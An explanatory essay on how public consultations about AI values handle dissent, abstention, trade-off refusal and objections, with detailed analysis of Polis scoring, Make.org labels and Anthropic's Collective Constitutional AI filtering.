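# Dissent, Abstention and Refusal in Public Input on AI Values

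## How the public is asked about AI's values, and five answers that do not fit

A public input process is any organised attempt to collect views from the public for use in a decision. AI companies, governments and civic groups now use surveys, online votes and citizens' assemblies to help decide how AI systems should behave. The organiser of a process sets the question, recruits participants and reports the result. Most participants answer in the form the organiser expected, but others disagree with nearly everyone else, skip the question, decline to weigh one value against another, object to the question itself, or want no such AI system at all. How the organiser handles these answers affects both the result and what the organiser can honestly say about it.

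### Where a chatbot's values come from

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to answer requests the way they want. Human preference data is one tool for this further training. A rater reads two or more answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer gathers many such choices, trains a separate model to predict them, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well on that model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to prefer cautious answers about abortion, for example, the chatbot becomes cautious about it without anyone having to write a rule.

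Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI first released the Model Spec in May 2024 and updates it regularly, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes. *Living constitutions* (2026) defines an AI constitution as a structured statement of the principles, values and limits a system should follow, including what to put first in hard cases. Developers use these rules in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the document to generate practice conversations, answers that fit its values and rankings of possible answers, all of which the company can use to train later models. Written rules can therefore also become preference data, with a model rating the answers.

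Some of what these documents say is controversial, though much is not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can switch off, from defaults, which hold until somebody asks for something else. The guidance on moral controversy is a default. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to answer questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by presenting relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance", but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Somebody had to decide that the assistant should stay neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, want Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally to avoid unsolicited political opinions.

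### Why ask the public

OpenAI says that models often work where no single moral answer commands everyone's agreement, and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. The company had already paid ten teams to try out ways of collecting public views, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) said that public involvement would better align models with "the values of humanity". *Living constitutions* makes a stronger claim for models with state backing. It argues that a public mandate gives the exercise a democratic legitimacy that commercial developers cannot claim, and that a country without its own AI constitution is left, at best, with the values of the leading model providers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out a practical advantage of written principles, which the public can read and debate far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

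None of this yet shows that the public ought to decide. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) treat that question most carefully, in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether moral questions have objective answers at all. A developer therefore cannot defend its rules by proving them correct. Advocates of public input hope to justify the rules politically instead, by giving the people who live under them a say.

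Some of the arguments are about results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that work against particular groups. Crowds may also judge better than individuals. Advocates of that idea usually cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a vote between a right option and a wrong one. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 of them is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. Steingrüber and Baum object that real voters almost never meet these conditions, and that although weaker versions of the theorem exist, someone would have to show that they hold for AI. A panel of experts could also invoke the theorem. And because the theorem presupposes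 a correct answer, people who favour a public vote because they doubt that there is one cannot easily rely on it.

Some also argue that leaving the rules to experts is wrong regardless of the results, because it gives some people illegitimate authority over others or coerces them. Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion argument is more promising, since an assistant can restrict what its user does without issuing any command. Suppose a shopping assistant's rules forbid it to buy meat. If the user can easily go elsewhere, nobody has coerced them, just as a vegan shop doesn't coerce its customers. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, whoever wrote its rules is restricting what the user can do and owes them a justification. A fair public process might supply one, but advocates would have to show that such coercion really occurs, that it would otherwise be wrong, that a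 public process can justify it, and that experts could not avoid or justify it by other means. Each of these claims can be challenged. For example, keeping several differently aligned assistants on the market might remove the coercion without any vote, and a set of rules that everyone accepts might be too minimal to regulate anything. Steingrüber and Baum end up favouring a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopoly, which seems a fair conclusion given how unfinished these arguments are.

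### Three formats and the steps they share

In the format closest to ordinary model training, people rank or rate responses. For example, participants in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained their choices. The developer gets detailed reactions to concrete cases, and participants don't have to read a long rulebook. But someone must later work out what general rule, if any, the rankings support.

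When people vote on statements, they are judging general rules. In Polis, an online tool, participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how the Collective Constitutional AI project, with Anthropic's involvement, let members of the public suggest and vote on principles for a model. Inclusive.AI, one of the teams that OpenAI funded, gave each person voting tokens to distribute over many statements, so the totals reflected both the direction and the strength of people's views.

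A citizens' assembly is slower. A lottery draws a group that resembles the population, and *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists the stages its members work through: an agenda, expert hearings, debates and recommendations. The process is meant to make members justify their views to one another and let them change their minds. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that nobody can speed this up much without losing the benefit. An assembly also lets a member who dislikes the question say so aloud, and the others have to respond. Someone asked to rank four chatbot answers can object only in a comment box, if there is one, and the comment may go unread.

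In all three formats, the organiser chooses the question, recruits people, collects their answers, cleans the data, aggregates the answers into a result, and then either adopts the result or passes it to someone who can. An answer that does not fit can be lost at any of these steps, and sometimes the person is lost before giving one.

The choice of question causes much of this by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that the prompts it had pre-selected shaped the feedback it received. Recruitment causes more. OpenAI reported that some teams in its grant programme found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. Such a sample will contain too few opponents of AI, however carefully the organiser counts the answers. During cleaning, an analyst removes duplicates, spam and incomplete records,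 and may discard deliberate blanks because they look much like careless ones. The aggregation rule, which turns many individual answers into one result, may have no place for anything except a yes or a no.

Participants have the least control over whether developers adopt their input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted efforts to democratise alignment. That is a little too harsh, since OpenAI accepted some changes to the Model Spec after its survey, though its internal reviewers decided which ones. When Anthropic presented its January 2026 constitution, it named outside experts and earlier Claude models as its sources of feedback and did not mention a public process.

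### One question, five people

In a hypothetical consultation, an organiser wants to ask, "Should a chatbot give its own view on abortion when asked?" The organiser turns the question into a statement, "A chatbot should give its own view on abortion when asked", and offers three buttons: agree, disagree and pass. Most participants agree, but five do not.

Amina thinks the chatbot should set out the main arguments without taking a side. This is dissent, because she accepts the question but gives an answer that most others, or most of another group, reject. Her view need not be eccentric, since it is close to OpenAI's default for moral questions and would be the majority view among different people.

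Ben gives no position. He may not have one, may prefer to keep it to himself, or may just want to get to the next item. This is abstention, whether he presses pass, says "don't know" or leaves the item blank.

Carla has thought about the question a good deal. She believes that a straight question deserves a candid answer, but also that a machine talking to millions of people should not sway them on a matter of conscience. The organiser asks how much candour she would give up for how much restraint, and she declines to say, which is called trade-off refusal. Unlike Ben, who has withheld a position, she has one, which is that no one should set a rate for trading candour against restraint.

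Dev objects to the words "its own view". He says a chatbot has no view on abortion, only whatever the company trained into it, and the company should not be polling the public on how to present that. His answer is a rejection of the framing, a category that covers objections to the question, its options, its scope or the organiser's standing to ask. Steingrüber and Baum make a philosophical version of his complaint. They observe that any voting or discussion procedure rests on assumptions about what counts as fair, and that some of the people affected may reasonably reject those assumptions, in which case the procedure cannot be used to justify itself.

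Edith does not want chatbots to talk to people about abortion under any rule. This is outright opposition, the view that a technology, or a given use of it, should not exist or be deployed. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat whether to build a system for a given use as the first collective decision in its development, and accept that some people may think any use unethical. On that view, Edith has a good answer to a question that should have come earlier. By the time an organiser asks how a chatbot should behave, somebody else has usually decided whether to build it for that use.

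The simplest way to tell these people apart is to ask what would satisfy them. A different rule would satisfy Amina. Dev needs a different question or a different organiser asking it. Edith will accept nothing that leaves the chatbot answering. Real people will combine these positions; Edith, for example, may well share Dev's low opinion of the organiser.

The buttons record very little of this. Amina presses disagree, and Edith quite possibly does too, since she thinks a chatbot should not discuss abortion, let alone offer opinions on it. Dev might press disagree because the statement assumes something false, or pass because he refuses to go along with that assumption. Ben and Carla both pass. Ranking is worse in one respect, because if Edith has to rank four answers to finish the task, her ranking enters the data as an ordinary preference about how chatbots should talk. People who boycott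 a consultation, as groups in Canada and France have done, leave no responses in its data.

Published results can be just as hard to interpret. In every session run by the Collective Dialogues team, another of the ten teams that OpenAI funded, a small group felt strongly that it was wrong "no matter what" to restrict AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes they strongly disagreed with. They certainly dissented, but "no matter what" may also mean that they refused to weigh access to information against any other value. The organiser cannot tell from a vote count whether they did.

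### What the organiser needs from the answers

Every organiser is under pressure to produce a rule, a ranking or at least a clear majority, because a developer cannot train a model on a list of objections. But the organiser also wants to say that the results represent the public, and that claim is weaker if only the people who answered as asked are counted. Some invented figures show how these two pressures affect the same data. Suppose 100 people vote on the abortion statement, and somebody later interviews them all about their reasons.

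| Reason behind the vote | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the question, sides with the majority | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Trade-off refusal | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rejection of the framing | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Outright opposition | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The organiser could report that 60% of participants agree. It could drop the passes and report 71% (60 of 85). If it also used the interviews to set aside everyone who rejected the framing or opposed the technology, it could report 83% (60 of 72). All three figures are arithmetically correct. The last comes from the most careful sorting of reasons and gives the rule its largest majority, so understanding the objectors better does not by itself help them. An organiser who publishes 83% without adding that 28 of the 100 participants took no side on the question as put has used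 the interviews to leave objectors out of the result.

How much this matters depends on why the organiser asked. If the aim was to improve the rules, losing an answer can mean losing useful information. Ben's pass may be no use to a developer, but Dev may have spotted a real fault in the wording. The coercion argument sets a stricter standard. Users who already endorse a rule have little to complain about when a chatbot enforces it, so the justification is owed to people who will live with the chatbot and do not accept its rules. In this example, they include Amina, Dev and Edith.

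## Abstention: what "pass", "don't know" and silence mean

In the invented consultation on abortion, 15 of the 100 participants pressed pass. Eight of them, including Ben, were classed as plain abstainers based on the interviews, but people can have very different reasons for giving no position.

| Reason for passing | What the person might say | What might produce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | "I've never thought about it." | Information and time, if anything |
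| Uncertainty | "Probably yes, but I'm not sure." | A scale with room for weak views |
| Conflict between two views | "I can see strong reasons both ways." | Time, or a narrower statement |
| Indifference | "I'd be happy with either." | Nothing, and the organiser hardly needs one |
| Not understanding | "What counts as its own view?" | A clearer statement |
| Hiding an unpopular view | "I'd rather not say what I think." | Privacy |
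| Protest | "You shouldn't be asking me this." | A different question or organiser |

Some of these reasons overlap with other responses. A person torn between two views may still choose one later, whereas Carla has already decided not to weigh them. People who pass in protest are often rejecting the framing, as Dev does, but less openly.

People who never saw the statement didn't abstain, so they don't belong in the table. In a large online process they usually far outnumber the abstainers, and an organiser who stores both as blanks can no longer tell the two groups apart.

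Users of Loomio, a tool for group decisions, have run into the same ambiguity. In *Abstention do Loomio voting options foster participation*, Balli (2015) complained that the "abstain" option lumped together people who were undecided, did not care, would accept whatever the group chose or thought the vote was illegitimate. Balli proposed separate options for "undecided" and "abstain" and put the idea to a vote on Loomio. One user disagreed, saying it would complicate simple software, and another abstained because they were still uncertain.

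### Whether there is an opinion to withhold

Survey researchers have argued for sixty years about how many of the opinions they collect are real. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, started the argument in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

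One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers from 1956 predicted those from 1958 and 1960 about equally well. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1958 ones better. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that the rest were answering more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes. Bishop and colleagues showed this more directly in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980) by asking people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third offered an opinion if the interviewer did not first ask whether they had one.

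Christopher Achen replied to Converse in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could cause much of this instability. Once he corrected for measurement error, the underlying opinions looked far more stable. Zaller and Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people hold several considerations on an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind first. If they are right, many people who change their answers are torn, rather than lacking an opinion or misreading the question, and a pass might describe them better than a yes or a no.

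After Converse, many researchers recommended a "no opinion" option so that people without views would not invent them. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested this advice in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. In nine experiments across three household surveys, they asked some respondents questions with the option and others the same questions without it. If the option had mainly removed random answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time, but they were not. People chose the option more often if they had less education, if they were making little effort, if the question came late in the survey, or if they answered secretly rather than aloud. The researchers concluded that some people who chose it had real opinions and wanted to avoid the work of reporting them.

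In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998), Carson and colleagues asked people how they would vote on a programme to prevent oil spills if it would cost them money. Some respondents could also answer that they would not vote. When the researchers counted those who chose this answer as voting against, the results matched those from respondents without the option. In this experiment, at least, declining to vote resembled a polite way of voting against the programme.

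According to these findings, a pass button keeps some people from making up an answer but lets others hide one they have. Most people have had less occasion to think about how a chatbot should handle abortion than about ordinary political questions, so made-up answers are probably the greater danger here, and a pass button is worth having. But Krosnick's results are a good reason not to assume that everyone who presses it has no view.

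In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), Adam Berinsky studied how dropping people who say "don't know" affects the results of American surveys on racial integration in schools. He estimated the missing opinions with a statistical model that linked whether a person answers to what the answer would be. He found that many opponents of integration said "don't know" to avoid stating an unpopular view, so the published figures overstated support. He then applied the method to the 1989 election for mayor of New York. Late polls had given David Dinkins, who was Black, double-digit leads over Rudolph Giuliani, but Dinkins won by less than three points. Berinsky's corrected estimates were closer to the result than the raw polls were.

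The bias can also run the other way. In his later work on welfare policy, Berinsky found that poorer people, who tend to support more generous programmes, were also less likely to state an opinion, largely because they had fewer resources for forming a coherent one. Leaving out those who gave no opinion made the public look less supportive of welfare than it was.

His corrections depend on the model. Separating the two parts convincingly requires a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think, and such variables are hard to find. Later research also suggests that people hide their views less than the New York case might suggest. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, collected three decades of experiments that let people reveal sensitive views indirectly. The gap between direct and indirect answers was typically under ten percentage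 points, and in some fields close to zero. An anonymous vote on a screen should reduce the pressure further, since there is no interviewer. Berinsky's welfare result is probably more relevant to AI consultations than the New York one, because anonymity doesn't help people who have had little chance to form a view.

### When missing answers can safely be ignored

Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out when an analysis can ignore the reasons data are missing. Suppose 1,000 people have a view on a statement and exactly half agree with it. If each person tosses a coin to decide whether to answer, about half of those who answer will still agree, so the missing answers make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

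Now suppose 500 of the people are young, with 70% agreeing, and the other 500 are old, with 30% agreeing, so 50% agree overall. If half of the young people pass and all of the old people answer, the organiser sees 325 agreements among 750 answers, or 43%. Weighting the age groups by their true sizes restores the 50%, as long as the young people who passed think like the young people who answered.

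Weighting fails when people stay silent because of the opinion they hold. If 1,000 people are evenly split, and 40% of those who disagree pass because their view is unpopular while everyone who agrees answers, the organiser sees 500 agreements among 800 answers, or 62.5%. The organiser can't detect this from the recorded votes, but can still report a range. In the invented abortion vote, with 60 agreeing, 25 disagreeing and 15 passing, support lies between 60% and 75% if everyone who passed has a view. But some people pass because they have no opinion, and for them "no opinion" is a complete answer.

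Missing votes in a parliament can carry information. *Two-Way Latent Grouping Model for User Preference Prediction* (2012) used 514,983 votes by British members of parliament on 1,272 issues in 1997. About 40% of possible votes were missing because members were away or had tactical reasons not to take a stand, and neither kind of absence was random.

In online public input processes, most missing votes arise because nobody can read every statement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reported 38,252 votes from 1,002 participants, or about 38 each, although the paper's own figure is 34. Since 275 statements remained after moderation, a typical participant voted on about one in seven or eight. If software picks statements without regard to what a person thinks, the organiser can fairly safely ignore missing votes when calculating support for each statement.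 Ignoring them is less safe if people leave early because they dislike what they see.

Even harmless gaps need their own code. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) uses one value for approval, another for non-approval and a star for an unknown attitude. This separates people who weren't asked from people who were opposed, but it leaves no obvious code for Ben, who saw the statement and chose neither. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) analysed Polis conversations with votes coded as agree, disagree or missing, and used an algorithm to infer the missing ones. If a pass is coded as missing in such an analysis, it is replaced with a guess about how the person would have voted. That is a reasonable way to estimate Ben's view of a statement he never saw, but it overrides his choice if he saw the statement and declined to vote on it.

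### What Polis does with a pass

Polis distinguishes a pass from an unseen statement, though not in a way that participants would expect. According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software counts agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, it fills in the average of other people's votes on it. It then draws a map that places people with similar votes near one another, and finds opinion groups on that map.

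In the abortion example, the average vote is (60 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.35. Before drawing the map, Polis subtracts this average from every vote, so agreement becomes 0.65, disagreement −1.35 and a pass −0.35. An unseen statement becomes 0. Ben's pass therefore moves him slightly towards the people who disagreed, while a person who never saw the statement does not move. If 25 people had agreed and 60 had disagreed, the same pass would have moved him slightly towards the people who agreed. This is fair to someone whose view is midway between yes and no, but it makes little sense for someone who thinks the statement is confused.

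Passes also affect which statements people see, because Polis shows statements with a higher priority score more often, and that score falls as the share of passes rises. If two statements each have 100 votes, including 30 agreements, but one has 10 passes and the other has 60, Small and colleagues' formula gives the first about five times the priority, other things being equal. Showing the second statement less often saves participants time if it is badly written. But if people are passing because it is painful or risky to answer, later participants become less likely to see it for that reason.

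Polis drops people who have voted on too few statements. *Minimum Voting Threshold*, from the documentation of the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, calls the minimum a "magic number", often seven. Passes count as votes, so with a minimum of seven, someone who passes on seven statements stays in the analysis, while someone who agrees with six and then leaves is dropped. Organisers can also lose the distinction between passing on a statement and not seeing it when they present the data. An example chart in the project's *Sparse Matrix* shows both in yellow.

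Polis's developers know that the "pass" button is ambiguous and want to keep it that way. In *An icon for "pass"?*, an online discussion among developers and users, one developer resisted any icon that would tie the button to a single meaning. The developer argued that people use it a lot, and that a catch-all option keeps the meaning of "agree" and "disagree" clear because nobody with mixed feelings has to press either. But when a Dutch group tried Polis, its test users were unsure what the third option meant and had little inclination to use it. One contributor suggested several buttons for different kinds of pass, all still counted as zero, which would let participants give their reasons without affecting the map.

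The Collective Constitutional AI project labelled its button "Pass / Unsure", and Huang and colleagues interpreted these votes as signs of "neutrality or indecision". *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, written by an experienced facilitator, agrees that a pass can be deliberately neutral but denies that it is indecision. It considers a pass legitimate when a statement mixes good and bad, rests on a premise the participant rejects or uses language that is too strong, and it urges people who pass to write a better statement themselves. This is good advice for Dev, who could submit "A chatbot has no views of its own" and see how others vote. But few people will take the trouble, and, as Connor (2026) notes in *Computing consensus*, Polis users cannot reply directly to a statement. In Collective Constitutional AI, they also had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were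 fewer, before they could add their own.

### Two polarization indices

How organisers interpret passes matters most when they condense the votes into a single number. Huang and colleagues measured disagreement with two polarization indices. The plain index for a statement is 1 minus the absolute difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree. It should be near 1 when people split evenly and near 0 when nearly everyone is on one side. The adjusted index multiplies this by the share of votes that are not passes, on the grounds that passes dilute polarization.

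| Agree | Disagree | Pass | Plain index | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Passes raise the plain index. Because the shares who agree, disagree and pass add up to 1, the index always equals the share who pass plus twice the smaller of the other two shares. If 40% agree with a statement, 60% pass and nobody disagrees, the statement still scores 0.6, which looks quite divisive.

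The adjusted index overcorrects. A statement that splits its voters 20% to 20%, with 60% passing, gets the same 0.4 as one that wins 80% to 20% with no passes. If everybody passes, the plain index is 1, which makes the statement the most divisive in the consultation, and the adjusted index is 0, which makes it the least. Neither is right. Refusal on that scale might mean that the statement is gibberish, or that people do not want to discuss its subject in front of a company.

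This flaw probably did not distort Huang and colleagues' overall finding that their participants mostly agreed. The median was 0.25 on the plain index and 0.23 on the adjusted one. A plain score of 0.25 means that at most 12.5% of voters were on the smaller side, and the small gap between the medians suggests that passes were uncommon on typical statements. But medians describe typical statements, and an organiser looking for abstention needs to find the unusual ones. Reporting both the share who passed and the split among those who answered would be better for this purpose. Huang and colleagues had the data to do so, because their chart of the statements that best distinguished the two opinion groups shows agreement, disagreement and passes in separate colours, with white space for people who did not see or vote on the statement.

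### Asking for a reason

Make.org, a French company that runs mass consultations, lets people say more about their votes. Before France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, the company asked the public, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" By the time the consultation closed in November 2024, 11,661 participants had cast 121,325 votes on 649 proposals, about ten each. Participants could agree, disagree or vote neutral.

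*L'Agenda citoyen*, Make.org's report on a 2022 election consultation, explains the company's usual method. The software shows each visitor a changing sequence of 12 proposals, and visitors cannot choose which ones they vote on. This is meant to give every proposal a minimum number of votes and an equal chance of success. Gaps in the data should therefore depend less on earlier voters' reactions than they do in Polis. After voting, people can add a label.

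According to the results page for *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, the ranking algorithm considered the labels "Favourite", "Realistic", "Obvious" and "Nonsense!" together with the agree and disagree votes. The page does not mention neutral votes when describing the ranking. *Consultation citoyenne* (2020) described a fuller rule for an earlier French consultation about life after Covid-19, in which similar labels weighted the votes for, against and neutral, and a proposal needed at least 90 votes and 80% agreement to count as popular. Neither description gives the weights, so an outsider cannot recompute the ranking from them.

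The labels are a limited record of refusal. "Nonsense!" lets a participant dismiss another person's proposal, but not the organiser's question. It also seems to correspond to the French "Surtout pas !", which is closer in meaning to "absolutely not!", so French and English speakers may have used it for different reasons. Make.org's public code contains further labels for neutral voters who did not understand a proposal, have no opinion or do not care. These would separate three of the reasons behind Ben's pass. But the results page reports only "Favourite" and "Realistic" shares for the most popular ideas, and gives no reasons for neutral votes.

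That is a pity, because some proposals drew many neutral votes. On the proposal that AI must help change the lives of homeless people, 41% agreed and 26% disagreed, which leaves 33% who presumably voted neutral. They may have found it too vague, or had no idea how AI would do this. But on a proposal to ban AI outright, 44% agreed and 38% disagreed, which leaves only 18%.

Even a neutral vote may not mean that the voter holds a middle position. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, followed up survey respondents who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" and asked whether they held a middle position. Most had no opinion and had picked the middle to avoid admitting it. If Make.org's 80% threshold applies to percentages that include neutral votes, a neutral vote from someone with no opinion makes the threshold as hard to reach as a vote against the proposal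 does.

An organiser that wants to avoid cluttering the screen could ask only a random sample of those who pass why they did so, using one short question with "I don't understand" and "I object to the question" among the answers. If 200 people pass on a statement and 50 of them explain why, the organiser will have a rough estimate of the reasons for all 200, and can use it to decide whether to rewrite the statement, offer more privacy or leave people alone.

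## Dissent, and filters that keep only what groups share

Amina's vote is easier to interpret than Ben's because she accepts the question and presses disagree. Under simple majority rule, the organiser would still adopt the statement, since 60 of the 100 participants agree with it. To avoid overriding people like her, some organisers keep only the statements that every opinion group supports. The best-documented case is Collective Constitutional AI, the alignment pilot that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to give the public more say over AI.

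### Who took part, and what they could propose

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match by race. The organisers first asked people which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and which kinds of news they had read in the past four months. Only those who ticked generative AI both times could take part. In trial runs without these questions, participants had submitted spam and off-topic text.

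Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But passing the screening required much more than having heard of it. Someone who had read about chatbots, disliked them and never mentioned them at home would have failed. The screening probably excluded more indifferent people than opponents, but Huang and colleagues report nothing about the views of the people they excluded.

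The website invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and explained that researchers would train a chatbot on the result. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements as examples of usable rules, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted on these statements, including eight that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial, such as one about prioritising marginalised communities and one about protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful.

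Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that someone who thought all the statements missed the point had to vote on 30 of them before saying so.

### What the moderators removed

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. CIP did all the moderating, using criteria fixed in advance. According to Huang and colleagues, the criteria excluded statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible, and statements about what a product can do rather than the values it should follow. Where possible, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how AI should treat its users.

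The moderators removed some statements as irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Neither could work as a principle, because training a model to prefer some answers over others cannot give it a way to contact the police or access to current news. The moderators also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record. The proposal may be a bad idea, but a participant could reasonably have thought it was relevant because it is a view about who should be allowed to use the technology.

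Edith could have met these criteria by writing "The AI should not discuss abortion", since a model can follow that rule. "Companies should not build chatbots" would almost certainly have failed, because choosing between two chatbot answers cannot put it into effect. Huang and colleagues mention no statement that opposed AI altogether or objected to the exercise. This is weak evidence that nobody wrote one, since they quote only a few of the removed statements and do not report how many were removed for each reason. They released the data from before and after cleaning, so other researchers can check for such statements.

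Of the published examples, the statement closest to outright opposition is "AI should not give advice", which would rule out much of what people use chatbots for. It passed moderation but failed because few participants agreed with it, so it would also have lost an ordinary majority vote.

A broader question can leave moderators with less to remove. In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill asked more than 1,000 Americans for their views on AI in general. They kept about 1,000 statements written by participants and removed 300, or roughly a quarter, compared with three-quarters in Collective Constitutional AI. Opposition to AI would presumably have been on topic in their study, but they were collecting opinions and did not need to turn them into training rules.

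### How group-aware consensus works

Polis finds the opinion groups on its map of participants with k-means. The software picks a centre for each group, assigns every participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, *The Structure of Bridging*, 2026). It found two groups in Collective Constitutional AI.

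Polis then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates:

support in a group = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

group-aware consensus = support in group 1 × support in group 2 × …

The result lies between 0 and 1. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. They make little difference once a group has cast many votes, but they keep statements that few people have seen from scoring high. If four members of each of two groups vote on a statement and all eight agree, it scores only 0.69.

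The project's *Representative Comments* counts passes among "all votes", so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does, even if the person who passed has no objection to the statement. Suppose that in each of two large groups 80% agree with a statement, 5% disagree and 15% pass. The statement scores 0.64. If Polis ignored the passes, it would score 0.89.

RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* includes a vote on AI and faith. In it, 24 people agreed that communities should be able to shape AI tuned to their own values, 3 disagreed and 9 passed. In one bloc 86% agreed, but in the other only 31% did. Multiplying those rates gives about 0.27, which is very low for a statement that only three people opposed. Most people in the second bloc who did not agree must have passed.

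Collective Constitutional AI kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach this score with about 85% support in each, or with 100% in one and 72% in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other would score only 0.45.

| Number of groups | Support needed in each to score 0.723 | Score with 85% support in each |
|---|---|---|
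| 2 | 85% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.44 |

The same opinions therefore score lower if the software divides people into more groups, so a cut-off that suits one consultation may be far too strict for another. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate among the groups instead of multiplying. A statement with 85% support in every group then scores 0.85 however many groups there are.

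The cut-off was also high by the standards of the Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis and expects the score to favour statements with 70–80% support in every group. With two groups, such statements score between 0.49 and 0.64, so Collective Constitutional AI would have rejected them all.

### Which statements failed

The agreement cutoff of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from a judgment about how much agreement a rule should need. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the organisers wanted a public one of similar length because they were not sure their training method would work on anything very different. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, and the last statement they added scored 0.723. If Anthropic's document had been shorter, a statement would have needed stronger public agreement to be included.

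Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cutoff. Many of these must have been popular, since even a statement that 84% of each group supported would have scored 0.71 and been excluded.

The paper's appendix gives six examples of statements that failed. Four had low overall agreement. One was the statement about advice, and the others said that AI should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should have emotion, and that it should be an ordained minister. The remaining two divided the opinion groups. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues describe these two as conflicting public statements, but the organisers had written both as seeds.

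Most of the other controversial seeds also disappeared. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 principles that resulted. Of the eight seeds marked as potentially controversial, only the one about conspiracy theories has a close match there. The seven without a close match include support for democracy and respect for non-Western perspectives. Of the other 13 seeds, at least nine have close matches. The comparison is small and depends on what counts as a match, but the result is what one would expect from a filter that selects for agreement.

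Some of the surviving principles are so vague that it is hard to imagine anyone voting against them. They tell the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Others are more useful. The public wanted a chatbot that accommodates people with disabilities, asks for clarification when it does not understand, and cannot be tricked into ignoring its rules by someone claiming it is in training mode. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution, which had no specific principle on disability.

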